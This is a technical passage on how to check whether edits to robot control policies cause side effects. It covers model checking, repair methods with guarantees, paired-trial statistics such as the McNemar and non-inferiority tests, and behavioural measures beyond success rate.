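In a small enough world, a tester can examine every state that a policy might reach instead of a sample. Model checking does this, and computes the probability that the policy meets a written requirement. It needs a complete model of the world, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state after each action. Once the policy π has fixed the action in every state, only chance remains. The probability p(s) of meeting the requirement from state s then satisfies

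p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. States that fulfil the requirement have p = 1. States that violate it, or from which the policy can never fulfil it, have p = 0. This gives one equation per state, and a program solves them together. The answer has a small numerical error but no sampling error, so a comparison of p before and after an edit does not need repeated trials.

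Gross (2026) applied this in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* to small networks whose weights a language model had written. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must complete two jobs. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and the tank holds ten. Before it finishes both jobs, the taxi must never have fewer than four units left while carrying a passenger.

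In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then received a list of states where the network's choice was not optimal and edited the weights. This edit raised agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One further edit, which used the model checker's result, restored that probability to 1.

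Agreement with optimal actions is in effect a replay measure that gives every state equal weight, including states the policy never reaches. The first network made many poor choices, but only in states that did not affect the requirement. After the edit, poor choices remained in at most about 110 of the model's 6,880 states, but some of those states were on the taxi's route.

Model checking covers only the behaviour specified in the requirement. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and gave them a third job, which four completed with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Measuring selectivity this way would mean writing a separate requirement for each behaviour the edit should preserve.

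### Repairs that come with guarantees

Model checking finds damage after an edit, whereas some repair methods limit what the edit can do. The simplest guarantee covers a finite list of inputs. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) repaired a network that controls the ankle of a lower-leg prosthesis. A solver looked for new weights in one layer that would keep the network close to its training data, with the requirement that the network's outputs obey the safety limits on the samples used for the repair. The guarantee covers only those samples, so the network may still violate the limits on an input that lies between two of them.

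An edit with such a guarantee can also have side effects. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured these in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*. They added a second network that predicts the consequences of an action, such as the pressure on the wearer's heel, and adjusted the controller until the limits held on all the training samples. On test inputs where the original controller had already been safe, the controller's action error rose in all three test cases, by 2%, 7% and 30%. The method also depends on accurate predictions. In a simulated hospital, a wheeled robot reached its goal less than 90% of the time when the network that predicted collisions was less than 96% accurate.

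Changing fewer weights does not by itself make a repair more local. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that a single weight can affect a network's output everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, instead adds a small patch network. The method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input or zero, whichever is larger. The possible inputs to such a network divide into regions, and the output is a linear function of the input within each region. The patch adds a correction inside the faulty region, and its output drops to zero just outside it.

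In the worked example, the output should lie between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). The patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂ within the region containing that input, which lowers the output for (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. Outside the region and a thin border around it, the output is unchanged.

That guarantee covers one output at a time, but the action that makes a crash inevitable may come several steps before the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each. Its method, ReachECO, uses a model of the physics to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach. If the set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO works backwards to find an earlier cell where a different action would avoid that state.

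One of the controllers steered a simulated car and had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 rollouts, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to prove the controller safe. Sampled rollouts almost never entered some of those cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the analysis may have overestimated the set of states the car can reach.

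The controller's action in every other cell stays the same, but the car's path may change, because one changed action can take the car into cells it would not otherwise have entered. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, also keep the original policy everywhere except in a box around each new obstacle. They prove safety with a function that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative at the start, and can never become positive as the system moves. The average reward still fell by 16.2%, though some of that loss may be unavoidable because the system has to go around the obstacles.

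None of these methods yet covers a large VLA policy, because of both the network's size and the number of possible inputs. The prosthesis network had three hidden layers of 32 units, and the largest world Gross checked had 16,496 states. In Abbas and Seraj's experiments, π0.5 received two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 300,000 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^300,000 possible inputs.

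More fundamentally, model checking, ReachECO and Lv and colleagues' method all need a model of how the world responds. For a household robot, that model would have to bound every way a cloth might fold or a banana might roll, and the images the cameras might then record. A simulator is not enough for a proof because it produces only one possible future at a time. Someone would also have to define requirements such as "sets the glass down gently" in terms of the model's variables.

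The proof for the 65-row edit works on a policy with 3.6 billion weights because it depends only on which rows the policy reads. An engineer can get the same kind of guarantee for any edit by keeping both the original and edited weights and loading the edited ones only for a fixed list of instructions. Every other instruction then runs on the original policy, but the edit no longer helps with rewordings that aren't on the list.

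## Paired trials before and after an edit

Testers usually run rollouts in pairs, one of the unedited policy and one of the edited policy, with the same starting scene and instruction. In a simulator, they match the scenes by reusing the seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as where to place each object.

Matching the starts matters because some are much harder than others. If each policy had its own random starts, one could score higher because it got easier ones.

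### The four outcomes of a pair

Both rollouts may succeed, or both may fail. If only the edited policy succeeds, the pair is fixed, and if only the unedited policy succeeds, it is broken. These are the results of the cube-and-banana repair on the 128 held-out starts where Abbas and Seraj tested it:

| | Edited policy succeeds | Edited policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy succeeds | 25 | 2 (broken) |
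| Unedited policy fails | 81 (fixed) | 20 |

Of n = 128 pairs, f = 81 were fixed and b = 2 were broken, so successes rose from 27 to 106. The net change, (f − b)/n, is 61.7 percentage points. The 45 pairs with matching results do not affect this difference.

The exact McNemar test measures how surprising the split between fixed and broken pairs would be if both policies had the same success rate. In that case, a pair with differing results would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

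p = min(1, 2 · Σ C(f + b, k) / 2^(f+b)), summing k from 0 to the smaller of f and b

C(f + b, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from f + b. With 83 differing pairs, two of them broken, p = 2 × (1 + 83 + 3,403)/2⁸³, or about 7 × 10⁻²², so chance cannot plausibly explain the improvement.

A gradual change in the simulator cannot explain the improvement, because Abbas and Seraj ran the unedited policy first on half of the starts and the edited policy first on the other half. Successes rose from 13 to 50 of 64 in one half and from 14 to 56 in the other. The event logs also fit their diagnosis of the fault, since the unedited policy had dropped the cube outside the bowl in 75 of the 81 pairs that the edit fixed.

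Reports of such a comparison should include all four counts, because the two success totals do not determine how many pairs differed. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined claims of record scores on LIBERO, where most papers report only an average. From the published averages, they could prove that 19.8% of the claimed gains were statistically significant.

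### How much results vary without an edit

Ideally, the two trials in a pair would differ only in the edit. To check how close they come to this, a tester runs the unedited policy twice from each start and counts the pairs whose results differ.

About a third of outcomes flip this way in Abbas and Seraj's simulator, but the share depends on the task. Two runs of one edited policy had different outcomes on 28% of starts. In three comparisons on a block-stacking task, two runs of the unedited policy had different outcomes on 45% to 58% of starts. The policy succeeded in roughly 35% to 55% of those trials. Two unrelated runs with such success rates would differ about half the time, so matching the starts did not make the runs on that task noticeably more alike.

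The unedited policy put the butter box on the raisin box in 14 of 16 trials in its first run and 8 of 16 in its second. Six pairs went from success to failure and none went from failure to success, so the McNemar test gives p = 2/2⁶ = 0.03. The drop is significant at the usual 5% level, even though the policy had not changed. The first run was probably lucky, and an unusually good run tends to be followed by a worse one.

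One cause of such variation is the random noise from which π0.5 builds each action chunk. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a program that takes over from π0.5 when the robot stalls. Without that program, three runs from the same seed gave inconsistent results on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. When they also fixed the policy's noise, three runs from each of 100 starts always agreed, so all the variation in their simulator came from the policy.

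Some of Abbas and Seraj's paired trials began with different camera images, even though the seed and the robot's position were the same. They have not isolated the cause, but they suspect the graphics processor (GPU), which performs many calculations in parallel and may not round them identically each time. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a ball rolling into 27 stacked cubes, with 16 copies of the scene running at once. In Isaac Lab, which uses the same underlying simulator as Abbas and Seraj's experiments, the copies differed from one another, but repeating the whole run gave identical results, so it is sensible to run both policies in the same copy. *RoboDojo* (2026) also warns of small differences between GPUs in this simulator, although its overall scores stayed stable.

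Sometimes the two trials in a pair don't start from the same scene. In a later experiment by Abbas and Seraj, most batches of trials gave the second group of 16 a different set of starting scenes. They rechecked the comparisons on the 32 unaffected starts, and their conclusions held. Comparing the first camera images of each pair would reveal such a fault early.

Results can also shift between sessions. Sheng and colleagues ran identical code on the same 324 trials in eleven separate sessions, and the highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 9 points if the trials were independent, and somewhat more because they ran each seed three times. They found no trend over time and do not know the cause. An old score for the unedited policy is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning it alongside the edited one.

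Fixing the policy's noise makes pairs more alike. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) does this by deriving the noise for each chunk from the starting state and the chunk's position in the rollout. However, the noise floor can then be misleadingly low. Suppose an edit shifts every movement by a fraction of a millimetre and leaves the success rate at 50%. Two runs of the unedited policy are identical, so the noise floor is zero. The edited policy's rollout begins almost identically, but the difference grows until one gripper closes on the cube and the other just misses. The pair counts as fixed or broken, although the edit did not change the chance of success. Running several noise draws from each start avoids this mistake by letting the tester compare how often each policy succeeds from that start.

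### Thirty-seven fixed and thirty-seven broken

Noise can hide an edit's effect or create the appearance of one, as shown by the single-weight edit that makes the gripper close more readily. Abbas and Seraj first made the change in software, where lowering the gripper threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised successes at stacking a yellow block on a red one from 23 to 36 of 64 (p = 0.024). But in the same study, the unedited policy's successes rose from 26 to 35 when they ran it again. They then built the same shift into the policy's weights, and the edited and unedited policies each succeeded 27 times.

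Over 240 trials of seven tasks, 37 pairs went from failure to success after the edit and 37 went from success to failure, so the overall success rate did not change. These counts are consistent with two explanations. The edit may have changed nothing important, with all 74 flips due to noise, or it may have made the policy succeed from some starting states and fail from as many others, with noise causing the remaining flips.

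Rerunning the unedited policy on all 240 starts would help only a little. The share of differing pairs could differ between the two comparisons by about 8 percentage points, or 20 pairs, by chance. An edit could therefore change the results of a dozen starts without anyone noticing. To establish that the edit has broken the policy's behaviour from a particular start, a tester has to run both policies from that start many times.

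Sheng and colleagues use reruns as a control. On a task where the robot hits a block with a hammer, 63.5% of failed trials succeeded when their program intervened. But 43.2% of failed trials also succeeded on a plain rerun, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. Of the trials that had succeeded, 29.1% failed when the program intervened, compared with 36.8% on a plain rerun.

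The net change is less misleading. If the unedited policy's success rate is s, and an edit fixes a share ρ₊ of its failures and breaks a share ρ₋ of its successes, then

net change = ρ₊(1 − s) − ρ₋s

For the hammer task, where s was 54%, this gives a gain of 13.5 points. The net change in a rerun averages zero, because noise fixes as many pairs as it breaks. Noise therefore inflates both counts and makes the difference between them less precise, but does not bias it.

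### How many pairs a comparison needs

A pair contributes +1 to the difference if it is fixed, −1 if it is broken and 0 otherwise. Let q be the share of pairs that are fixed or broken. When the true difference is small, the standard error of (f − b)/n is about √(q/n). The smallest difference that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting, at the two-sided 5% level, is then

(1.96 + 0.84)√(q/n)

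The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a result must reach to count as significant. Adding 0.84 places the true difference far enough above that threshold for 80% of results to reach it. Abbas and Seraj take q = 0.3, which gives:

| Pairs | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 32 | 27 points |
| 64 | 19 points |
| 128 | 14 points |
| 256 | 10 points |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many pairs. Lowering q, the share of pairs whose outcomes differ, also helps, and a less random simulator can do that. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 65-row edit, outcomes differed in only 52 of 765 pairs, so q was about 0.07. The edit fixed 48 of those trials and broke 4, raising the overall success rate from 86.3% to 92.0%. With q that low, 765 pairs are enough to detect a difference of less than 3 percentage points.

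The smaller edits, of 18 and 20 rows, gained 3.1 and 1.7 points, both statistically significant on the full 765 instructions. An earlier check on 200 instructions had shown no significant gain, but 200 pairs could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points.

### Why finding no significant loss is not enough

On the retained set, the tester wants evidence that success has not fallen. Many evaluations run a McNemar test there and report no significant loss, but with few trials the test can miss even a large loss. With five pairs, an edit could turn all five successes into failures and p would still be 0.06.

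When Abbas and Seraj gave the policy with the cube-and-banana repair a tower of blocks to build, it succeeded in 14 of 32 trials, compared with 15 for the unedited policy. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 22. The edit may have done no harm to tower building, or it may have caused a quarter of the attempts to fail. A larger sample narrows the interval, but the absence of a significant difference still doesn't prove equivalence. *Power-of-Two Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons for Event-Driven Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) explicitly does not claim equivalence on that basis, even though it compares versions of a policy on 2,000 paired trials.

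A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the edit causes a loss of at least δ unless there is strong enough evidence against it. The edit passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change lies above −δ. With this test, running too few trials makes an edit more likely to fail.

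If the edit truly causes no loss, the number of pairs that gives it an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · q/δ²

For q = 0.3 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 740 pairs. This is an original calculation, not one from Abbas and Seraj, whose comparisons on other tasks used at most 64 pairs each. With 64 pairs and the same q, the margin would have to be about 17 points for an edit that causes no loss to have an 80% chance of passing.

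Tasks at which the unedited policy always succeeds take far fewer trials to check. If none of 59 independent pairs is broken, the tester can be 95% confident that the edit breaks fewer than 5% of starts. The policy put the cube in the bowl in 16 of 16 trials both before and after the repair, which rules out a breakage rate above about 17% at the same confidence level.

Measuring selectivity requires an equivalence test, because an unplanned improvement is also a side effect. The test checks whether the change, for better or worse, is within a set margin. Sheng and colleagues set the margin at 5 points before their main experiment and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fit inside it. They compared the learned program with a simple scripted retreat, and even with 972 pairs, the interval fit under one way of calculating the difference but not under another. They reported no detected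 difference and did not claim equivalence.

Passing an equivalence test still would not show that individual starts are unchanged, because the test concerns only the success rate.

### Acceptance rules

A simple rule for deciding which edits to keep may be less safe than it looks. In one of Abbas and Seraj's experiments, a language model edited a robot policy to try to improve how it stacked a yellow block on a red one. The model could keep an edit only if, in 32 practice pairs, the edited policy had more successes than the unedited one and failed in at most two pairs where the unedited one had succeeded. The first edit raised successes from 12 to 16, but it fixed eight failures and caused four new ones, so the rule rejected it.

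The limit of two takes no account of the noise floor. Suppose an edit is harmless, but 15% of pairs break by chance, as they would if 30% differed and half of those were broken. The probability that at most two of 32 independent pairs break is

0.85³² + 32 · 0.15 · 0.85³¹ + 496 · 0.15² · 0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% of harmless edits would therefore meet the second condition. This too is an original calculation.

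A useful edit may break pairs just as often. If the unedited policy succeeds 37.5% of the time and the edited one 60%, and the runs are independent, the chance that a pair breaks is 0.375 × 0.4, or 15% again. The rule would reject most edits with a benefit this large.

On the other hand, the rule hardly constrains edits to a policy that nearly always fails. The unedited policy succeeded in only 3 of the 32 practice trials of the cube-and-banana task, so no edit could have broken more than three pairs. A better rule would require the edited policy to show a significant gain on the target set and pass a non-inferiority test on each important retained task. If the number of broken pairs matters in itself, the limit should depend on how many pairs break when the unedited policy runs twice.

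### Practice trials and held-out trials

Someone who tries many edits and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten useless edits each get 32 pairs, with a fresh run of the unedited policy for each edit, and q = 0.3. Each measured change has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of the ten will appear to gain about 15 points on average. Held-out trials remove this bias if the edit is final before they begin.

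Abbas and Seraj's repair worked almost as well on the held-out starts as on the practice starts, raising the success rate by 62 points compared with 69. On the practice starts, successes rose from 3 to 25 of 32, with 22 pairs fixed and none broken. They later turned the method into a program that chose the recorded decisions by rule and built a new, smaller version of the repair. On 64 new starts, that version raised successes from 8 to 36. The method therefore works without hand-picked decisions, although the gain was smaller, at 44 points.

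Other gains shrank more. Sheng and colleagues measured an average improvement over four tasks of 6.9 points during development and 3.9 points in the final test. One of Abbas and Seraj's language-model editors produced an edit for picking up eyeglasses that gained 19 points during practice and 14 on held-out starts. The held-out gain was not statistically significant.

Researchers should not choose which trials are for practice and which are held out. Zhang and colleagues assigned each instruction by a fixed calculation on its identification code, so nobody could put the easy ones in the final test. Once an editor has seen results from held-out starts and changed the edit in response, those starts have become practice starts, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

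### Several tasks and several seeds

Testing many tasks produces false positives. If an edit does nothing and a tester checks 15 tasks at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is up to 54%. Holm's correction controls this risk. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by m, the second by m − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. When seven language-model editors each worked on a different task, the only successful edit had p = 0.0037, which became 0.026 after correction.

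In a search for damage, however, correcting for multiple comparisons makes real losses harder to detect. A tester can use the uncorrected results to choose which tasks to repeat, then judge the edit on fresh trials. To claim that the edit preserves every task, the tester must show non-inferiority on each one. This needs no correction, but it takes many trials because the edit must pass every test. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, it has only about a 3.5% chance of passing them all.

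Some studies, including *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), pool the pairs from all tasks and run one McNemar test. This has more power to detect a consistent change, but an edit that turns ten failures into successes on one task and ten successes into failures on another gets a p-value of 1. Studies that pool therefore also need to report the results for each task.

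Repeating the same starts with new seeds raises another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested their 20-row edit on practice instructions with several seeds:

| Seed | Pairs | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 512 | 14 | 0 |
| 37 | 512 | 7 | 1 |
| 73 | 381 | 2 | 4 |

Two smaller sets each added one fixed pair. Testing only seed 23 would have suggested that the edit never causes harm, while testing only seed 73 would have shown a slight loss. The results for the two seeds differ more than chance would usually allow, but seed 73 also covered fewer instructions, so the seed itself may not be the cause. The main held-out test used a single seed.

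The same instructions appear under several seeds, so the 1,533 pairs are not independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) points out that repeated seeds on one task leave the measured difference valid but can invalidate the exact McNemar test. If an edit breaks an instruction under one seed, it will probably break it under others, and the test would count the same damage several times. Sheng and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap, resampling starts with replacement while keeping all the repeats of a start together. They recalculate the difference 20,000 times to see how much it varies.

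With a fixed budget of N pairs, new starts are usually worth more than repeats. If each start gets m pairs, the variance of the average change is

(m·σ²_start + σ²_repeat)/N

where σ²_start measures how much the edit's true effect varies between starts, and σ²_repeat how much results vary at the same start. The variance is smallest when m = 1. Repeats remain useful for confirming a suspected break at one start, or when a benchmark has only a short list of starts. They do not make that list more representative. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs every policy with three seeds but notes that this varies only the simulator and the policy's noise over a fixed set of situations. Close agreement between the three runs is no guarantee of similar results elsewhere.

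### Pairs on a physical robot

Testers can't reset a physical scene with a random seed, and they can't put a crumpled shirt back exactly as it was. *CLIFT* (2026), which tests humanoid robots, uses the same fixed set of object layouts for every policy. For closer matching, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends overlaying a picture of the intended start on the live camera view and moving the objects until the two match. Testers can still fix the policy's own random noise, as the robot experiments in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) do.

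The robot's surroundings also change between tests. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four matched starts. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same starts. If someone had edited the policy in between and tested only the new version, they would have attributed the failures to the edit.

Testers should alternate the edited and unedited policies within a session and choose at random which one goes first in each pair. Running all the unedited trials in the morning and all the edited ones in the afternoon would mix the effect of the edit with changes in daylight and wear on the gripper. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise hiding from the evaluator which policy is running. An evaluator who hopes the edit works may place the cube where it is easier to grasp or count a doubtful grasp as a success.

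On a real arm, the same policy's score can vary a lot between tests. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained policies to put a green ball in a basket and tested each on ten fixed placements. When the same policy was tested twice, its scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. An edit that appears to raise or lower the success rate by 20 percentage points in ten trials may therefore have had no effect.

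*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot evaluations often stop at 10 to 60 trials. With 60 pairs and q = 0.3, an evaluator can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Ruling out a 5-point loss takes 740 pairs, which could take about 20 hours for a single task at Cowling's allowance of 30 seconds for each trial and 20 for resetting the scene. Snyder and colleagues shorten evaluations with sequential tests on graded scores, which let the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

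Pairing also requires careful records. Cowling compared the handwritten results of 1,340 trials with the robot's recordings and found 27 errors. Ten occurred because the operator had swapped neighbouring rows or entered them one line off. Such errors leave the total number of successes unchanged, but they assign results to the wrong starts and can make matching pairs look like fixed and broken ones.

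## Measuring how a task is carried out

A success count records only whether each rollout reached its goal. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) show a rollout in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and then put an orange in the bin by mistake. It still counted as a success because the simulator checks only for the final state the task requires. An edit could introduce errors like these, slow the robot down or make it press harder without changing the numbers of fixed and broken pairs.

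An edit can improve one part of a task and worsen another while barely changing the success rate. In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues urged robot researchers to report more than success rates. In one of their examples, one policy placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 trials and another did so in 14. The first policy failed mainly because it missed or dropped the bar. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the second policy had been an edited version of the first, the edit would have fixed the grasp and made the placement worse, with a net gain of only one successful trial.

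### The main measures

| Measure | What it records | Side effect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | The last step completed, such as grasping or lifting | Damage to one step that an improvement in another hides |
| Time to success | Control steps until the goal | Hesitation and repeated attempts |
| Path length | Total distance the gripper travels | Detours and aimless movement |
| Smoothness | How abruptly the motion changes | Jerky corrections |
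| Collisions and force | Unwanted contacts and how hard they are | Knocking things over, setting a glass down too hard |
| Slips | Held objects that leave the gripper unintentionally | A weaker or badly placed grasp |
| Coordination | Differences in height and speed between two arms | A tilted tray, after an edit that affects one arm more |
| Type of failure | What went wrong | One fault replacing another |

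Path length adds up the distances between successive gripper positions p. Smoothness is often measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which a program can estimate from four successive positions:

jerk = ‖pₜ₊₃ − 3pₜ₊₂ + 3pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ / Δt³

Here Δt is the time between positions. Another measure, SPARC (spectral arc length), uses the frequencies in the gripper's speed. A single clean reach contains mostly low frequencies, and stopping and starting adds higher ones. Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated SPARC for robots pushing a bowl. The smoothest and least smooth rollouts of one policy both succeeded. In the smoothest, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the least smooth, it moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

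Smoothness can mislead because a robot that barely moves is very smooth. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) therefore reports the rate of low-motion failures separately. It also measures the jump in commands when a new action chunk begins. An edit could enlarge this jump even if the motion within each chunk stays smooth. Of the five policies that Yang and colleagues tested, GR00T N1.6 had the smoothest motion by SPARC but succeeded in only 7.2% of trials, compared with 28% for π0.5.

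To measure progress through a task, RoboLab divides it into subtasks and each pick-and-place subtask into four events: grasping the object, holding it over the destination, letting go and finishing. By default, the graded score gives all of these equal weight, so a robot that has to move a cube and a banana scores 0.5 if it puts the cube in the bowl but never touches the banana. The score depends on how the task is divided. π0.5 succeeded more often on RoboLab's simple tasks than on its complex ones (29.7% against 13.5%), yet its average score was lower on the simple tasks (0.39 against 0.44), probably because complex tasks offer more partial credit. Comparing two versions of a policy on the same task avoids this problem, but an edit can still raise the score by improving an early step while lowering the success rate.

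*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by following instructions, defines a "dirty success" as a success with at least one collision and reports what share of successes are dirty. That share depends on how the program detects contact. Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move, so they miss collisions in which the robot slides along a wall. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) measures the severity of contact by the largest force, the number of contacts and the total impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. One hard knock and a long series of light touches can have the same total impulse, but only the hard knock is likely to break a glass.

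A tester can also write a rule and measure how close the robot comes to breaking it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted the robot to push a bowl without touching the table, so their rule required the gripper to stay above a certain height whenever its sensor detected contact. Software calculated a margin for each rollout, which was positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it did not. If the margin shrinks after an edit, a tester could notice the change before the robot breaks the rule. However, the margins were largest in rollouts where the robot missed the bowl, because the rule applied only during contact.

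### RoboEval

In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of such measures with success rates. They built eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a tray and packing a box, each with three or four versions that differ in where the objects are and which way they face. They used more than 3,000 human demonstrations to train six policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned one task at a time, and the other four were fine-tuned from larger pretrained models, two of them from π0.5.

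When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of trials and ACT in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. But π0.5's gripper travelled 4.6 metres on average, while ACT's travelled only 1.7 metres and had a quarter of the jerk. The two policies' rollouts lasted about equally long, so duration alone does not explain the extra distance. When stacking two blocks, GR00T and Diffusion Policy both nearly always failed, but GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per trial, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy. Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures.

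An edit that reduces jerk has not necessarily improved the robot's control. The policies' grippers moved with less jerk than those of human operators in 26 of 48 comparisons, although even the fastest policies took at least three times as long as people did. Wang and colleagues attribute the low jerk to the way policies generate actions, which smooths them, while people make abrupt corrections.

Wang and colleagues also found that success rate best separated the six policies. They compared the measures by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the policies divided by the mean. For success rate it was at least 1 under every condition, higher than for task progress and self-collisions. Slips and rollout length separated the policies least.

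This is a good reason to keep success as a main measure, but the ratio exaggerates its advantage. When most policies fail, the mean success rate is close to zero, so dividing by it gives a large result. On the pot-lifting task, the six success rates ranged from 0% to 52%, and their coefficient of variation is just over 1. For the failure rates, which contain the same information, it is below 0.3. The comparison also involves very different policies. An edited policy is usually much closer to its original, so a measure that separates GR00T from ACT may not detect the effect of an edit.

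### Event logs and the stacking edit

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can automatically log events such as grasps and drops. For example, in 15 of the held-out starts that the cube-and-banana repair fixed, the edited robot still dropped the cube outside the bowl, according to the logs, then recovered and finished the task.

They are also the main evidence about an edit that Abbas and Seraj tested on stacking three cubes. In every practice failure, the unedited policy stacked two cubes, then closed its empty gripper above them or pulled the top one off. A language model, Claude Opus, changed the weights of one unit in the action expert to keep the gripper open in that situation. It chose the new weights by contrasting 30 recorded decisions that should change with 62 that should not.

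In 32 practice trials, the edit reduced the decisions it targeted, those that closed the gripper on empty air at the stack, from 73 to 5. The robot reached the third cube in 27 trials instead of 24, but it still often failed to place it, and successes rose only from 16 to 17. On 64 held-out starts, successes rose from 35 to 39, which is not a significant gain (p = 0.585). From the success counts alone, a tester would probably have concluded that the edit did very little.

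Whether this edit was effective depends on its stated purpose. If it was meant to prevent closures on empty air, it was effective because it greatly reduced them, but there is no good evidence that it produced more finished stacks. The 73 closures are also not independent events, because one robot hovering above a stack can close its gripper many times.

Large changes in behaviour on retained tasks can go unnoticed in the same way. Another of Abbas and Seraj's edits strengthened the policy's response to the word "left" in an instruction to put a mustard bottle in the left bin. The unedited policy had carried the bottle left and right about equally often. The edited policy carried it left in 30 of 32 practice trials, but the bottle kept slipping from the gripper, and held-out successes rose only from 8 to 11 of 64. If an edit had accidentally caused this change of direction on a retained task,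 comparing success rates would probably not have revealed it.

Event counts can also fall without the policy improving. On 64 starts, the cube-and-banana repair reduced grabs of the wrong object from 2.89 to 0.19 per trial. The output-layer edit that failed in every rollout reduced them to zero, but it closed the gripper in the first action chunk of 94% of trials, before the arm had reached anything. Event definitions can be faulty too. Abbas and Seraj warn that RoboLab's definition of "wrong object first" includes too many cases, so they treat its totals as upper limits.

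### Comparing the time that successes take

The cube-and-banana repair helped the robot pick up eyeglasses more often, but successful pickups took an average of 224 steps with the repair and 158 without it. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the repair makes the policy more persistent with an object it is holding, but they have not tested this.

The two averages come from different sets of starts. The unedited policy succeeded from 22 of 64 starts and the edited one from 44, but both succeeded from only 13. The edited policy may have solved harder starts, which take longer. If it averaged 158 steps on the 13 shared starts, its other 31 successes would have to average about 252 steps to bring the overall average to 224, which is plausible if they included several attempts to grasp the glasses. The difference could therefore arise even if the repair did not slow the robot on any start it could already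 solve.

Comparing times only on starts where both policies succeed removes this problem. Coelho and Solowjow did this for their basket edit, which raised the success rate at putting objects into a basket from 67.7% to 84.4%, and found that the edited policy was just as fast. These starts are probably the easier ones, though, so the comparison could miss a delay that occurs only in difficult situations. It is also very imprecise when both policies succeed on only 13 starts, as in the eyeglasses test.

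The same problem affects collisions and force. *Prism-GRPO* looked at scenes where some rollouts succeeded and others failed. On each of four tasks, the successful rollouts had gentler contact in at least 89.5% of these scenes. An edit that raises the success rate will therefore tend to reduce the average force, even if successful rollouts are no gentler than before.

### How the basket edit shifted the failures

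The basket edit was meant to stop the gripper from closing beside an object instead of around it. As intended, it changed the robot's joint commands most near objects, where the median change was 2.4 to 3.5 times as large as at other stages of the task. The commands at those other stages also changed, so the edit did not act only during the grasp.

Across 505 scenes, missed grasps fell from 84 to 12. Cases where the robot lifted the object but it ended up back on the table also fell, from 38 to 17, although the edit did not target them. Failures at the basket rose from 12 to 19.

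That rise may only reflect the larger number of objects that reached the basket after the edit. Counting every success and every failure at the basket as having reached it, the number rose from 354 to 445. The failure rate at that stage went from 3.4% to 4.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is therefore best to divide failure counts at later stages by the number of rollouts that reached the stage. Even then, the situations being compared are not exactly the same, because the edited policy may bring more objects to the basket in an awkward grip.

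### Gripper flips and recovery from failure

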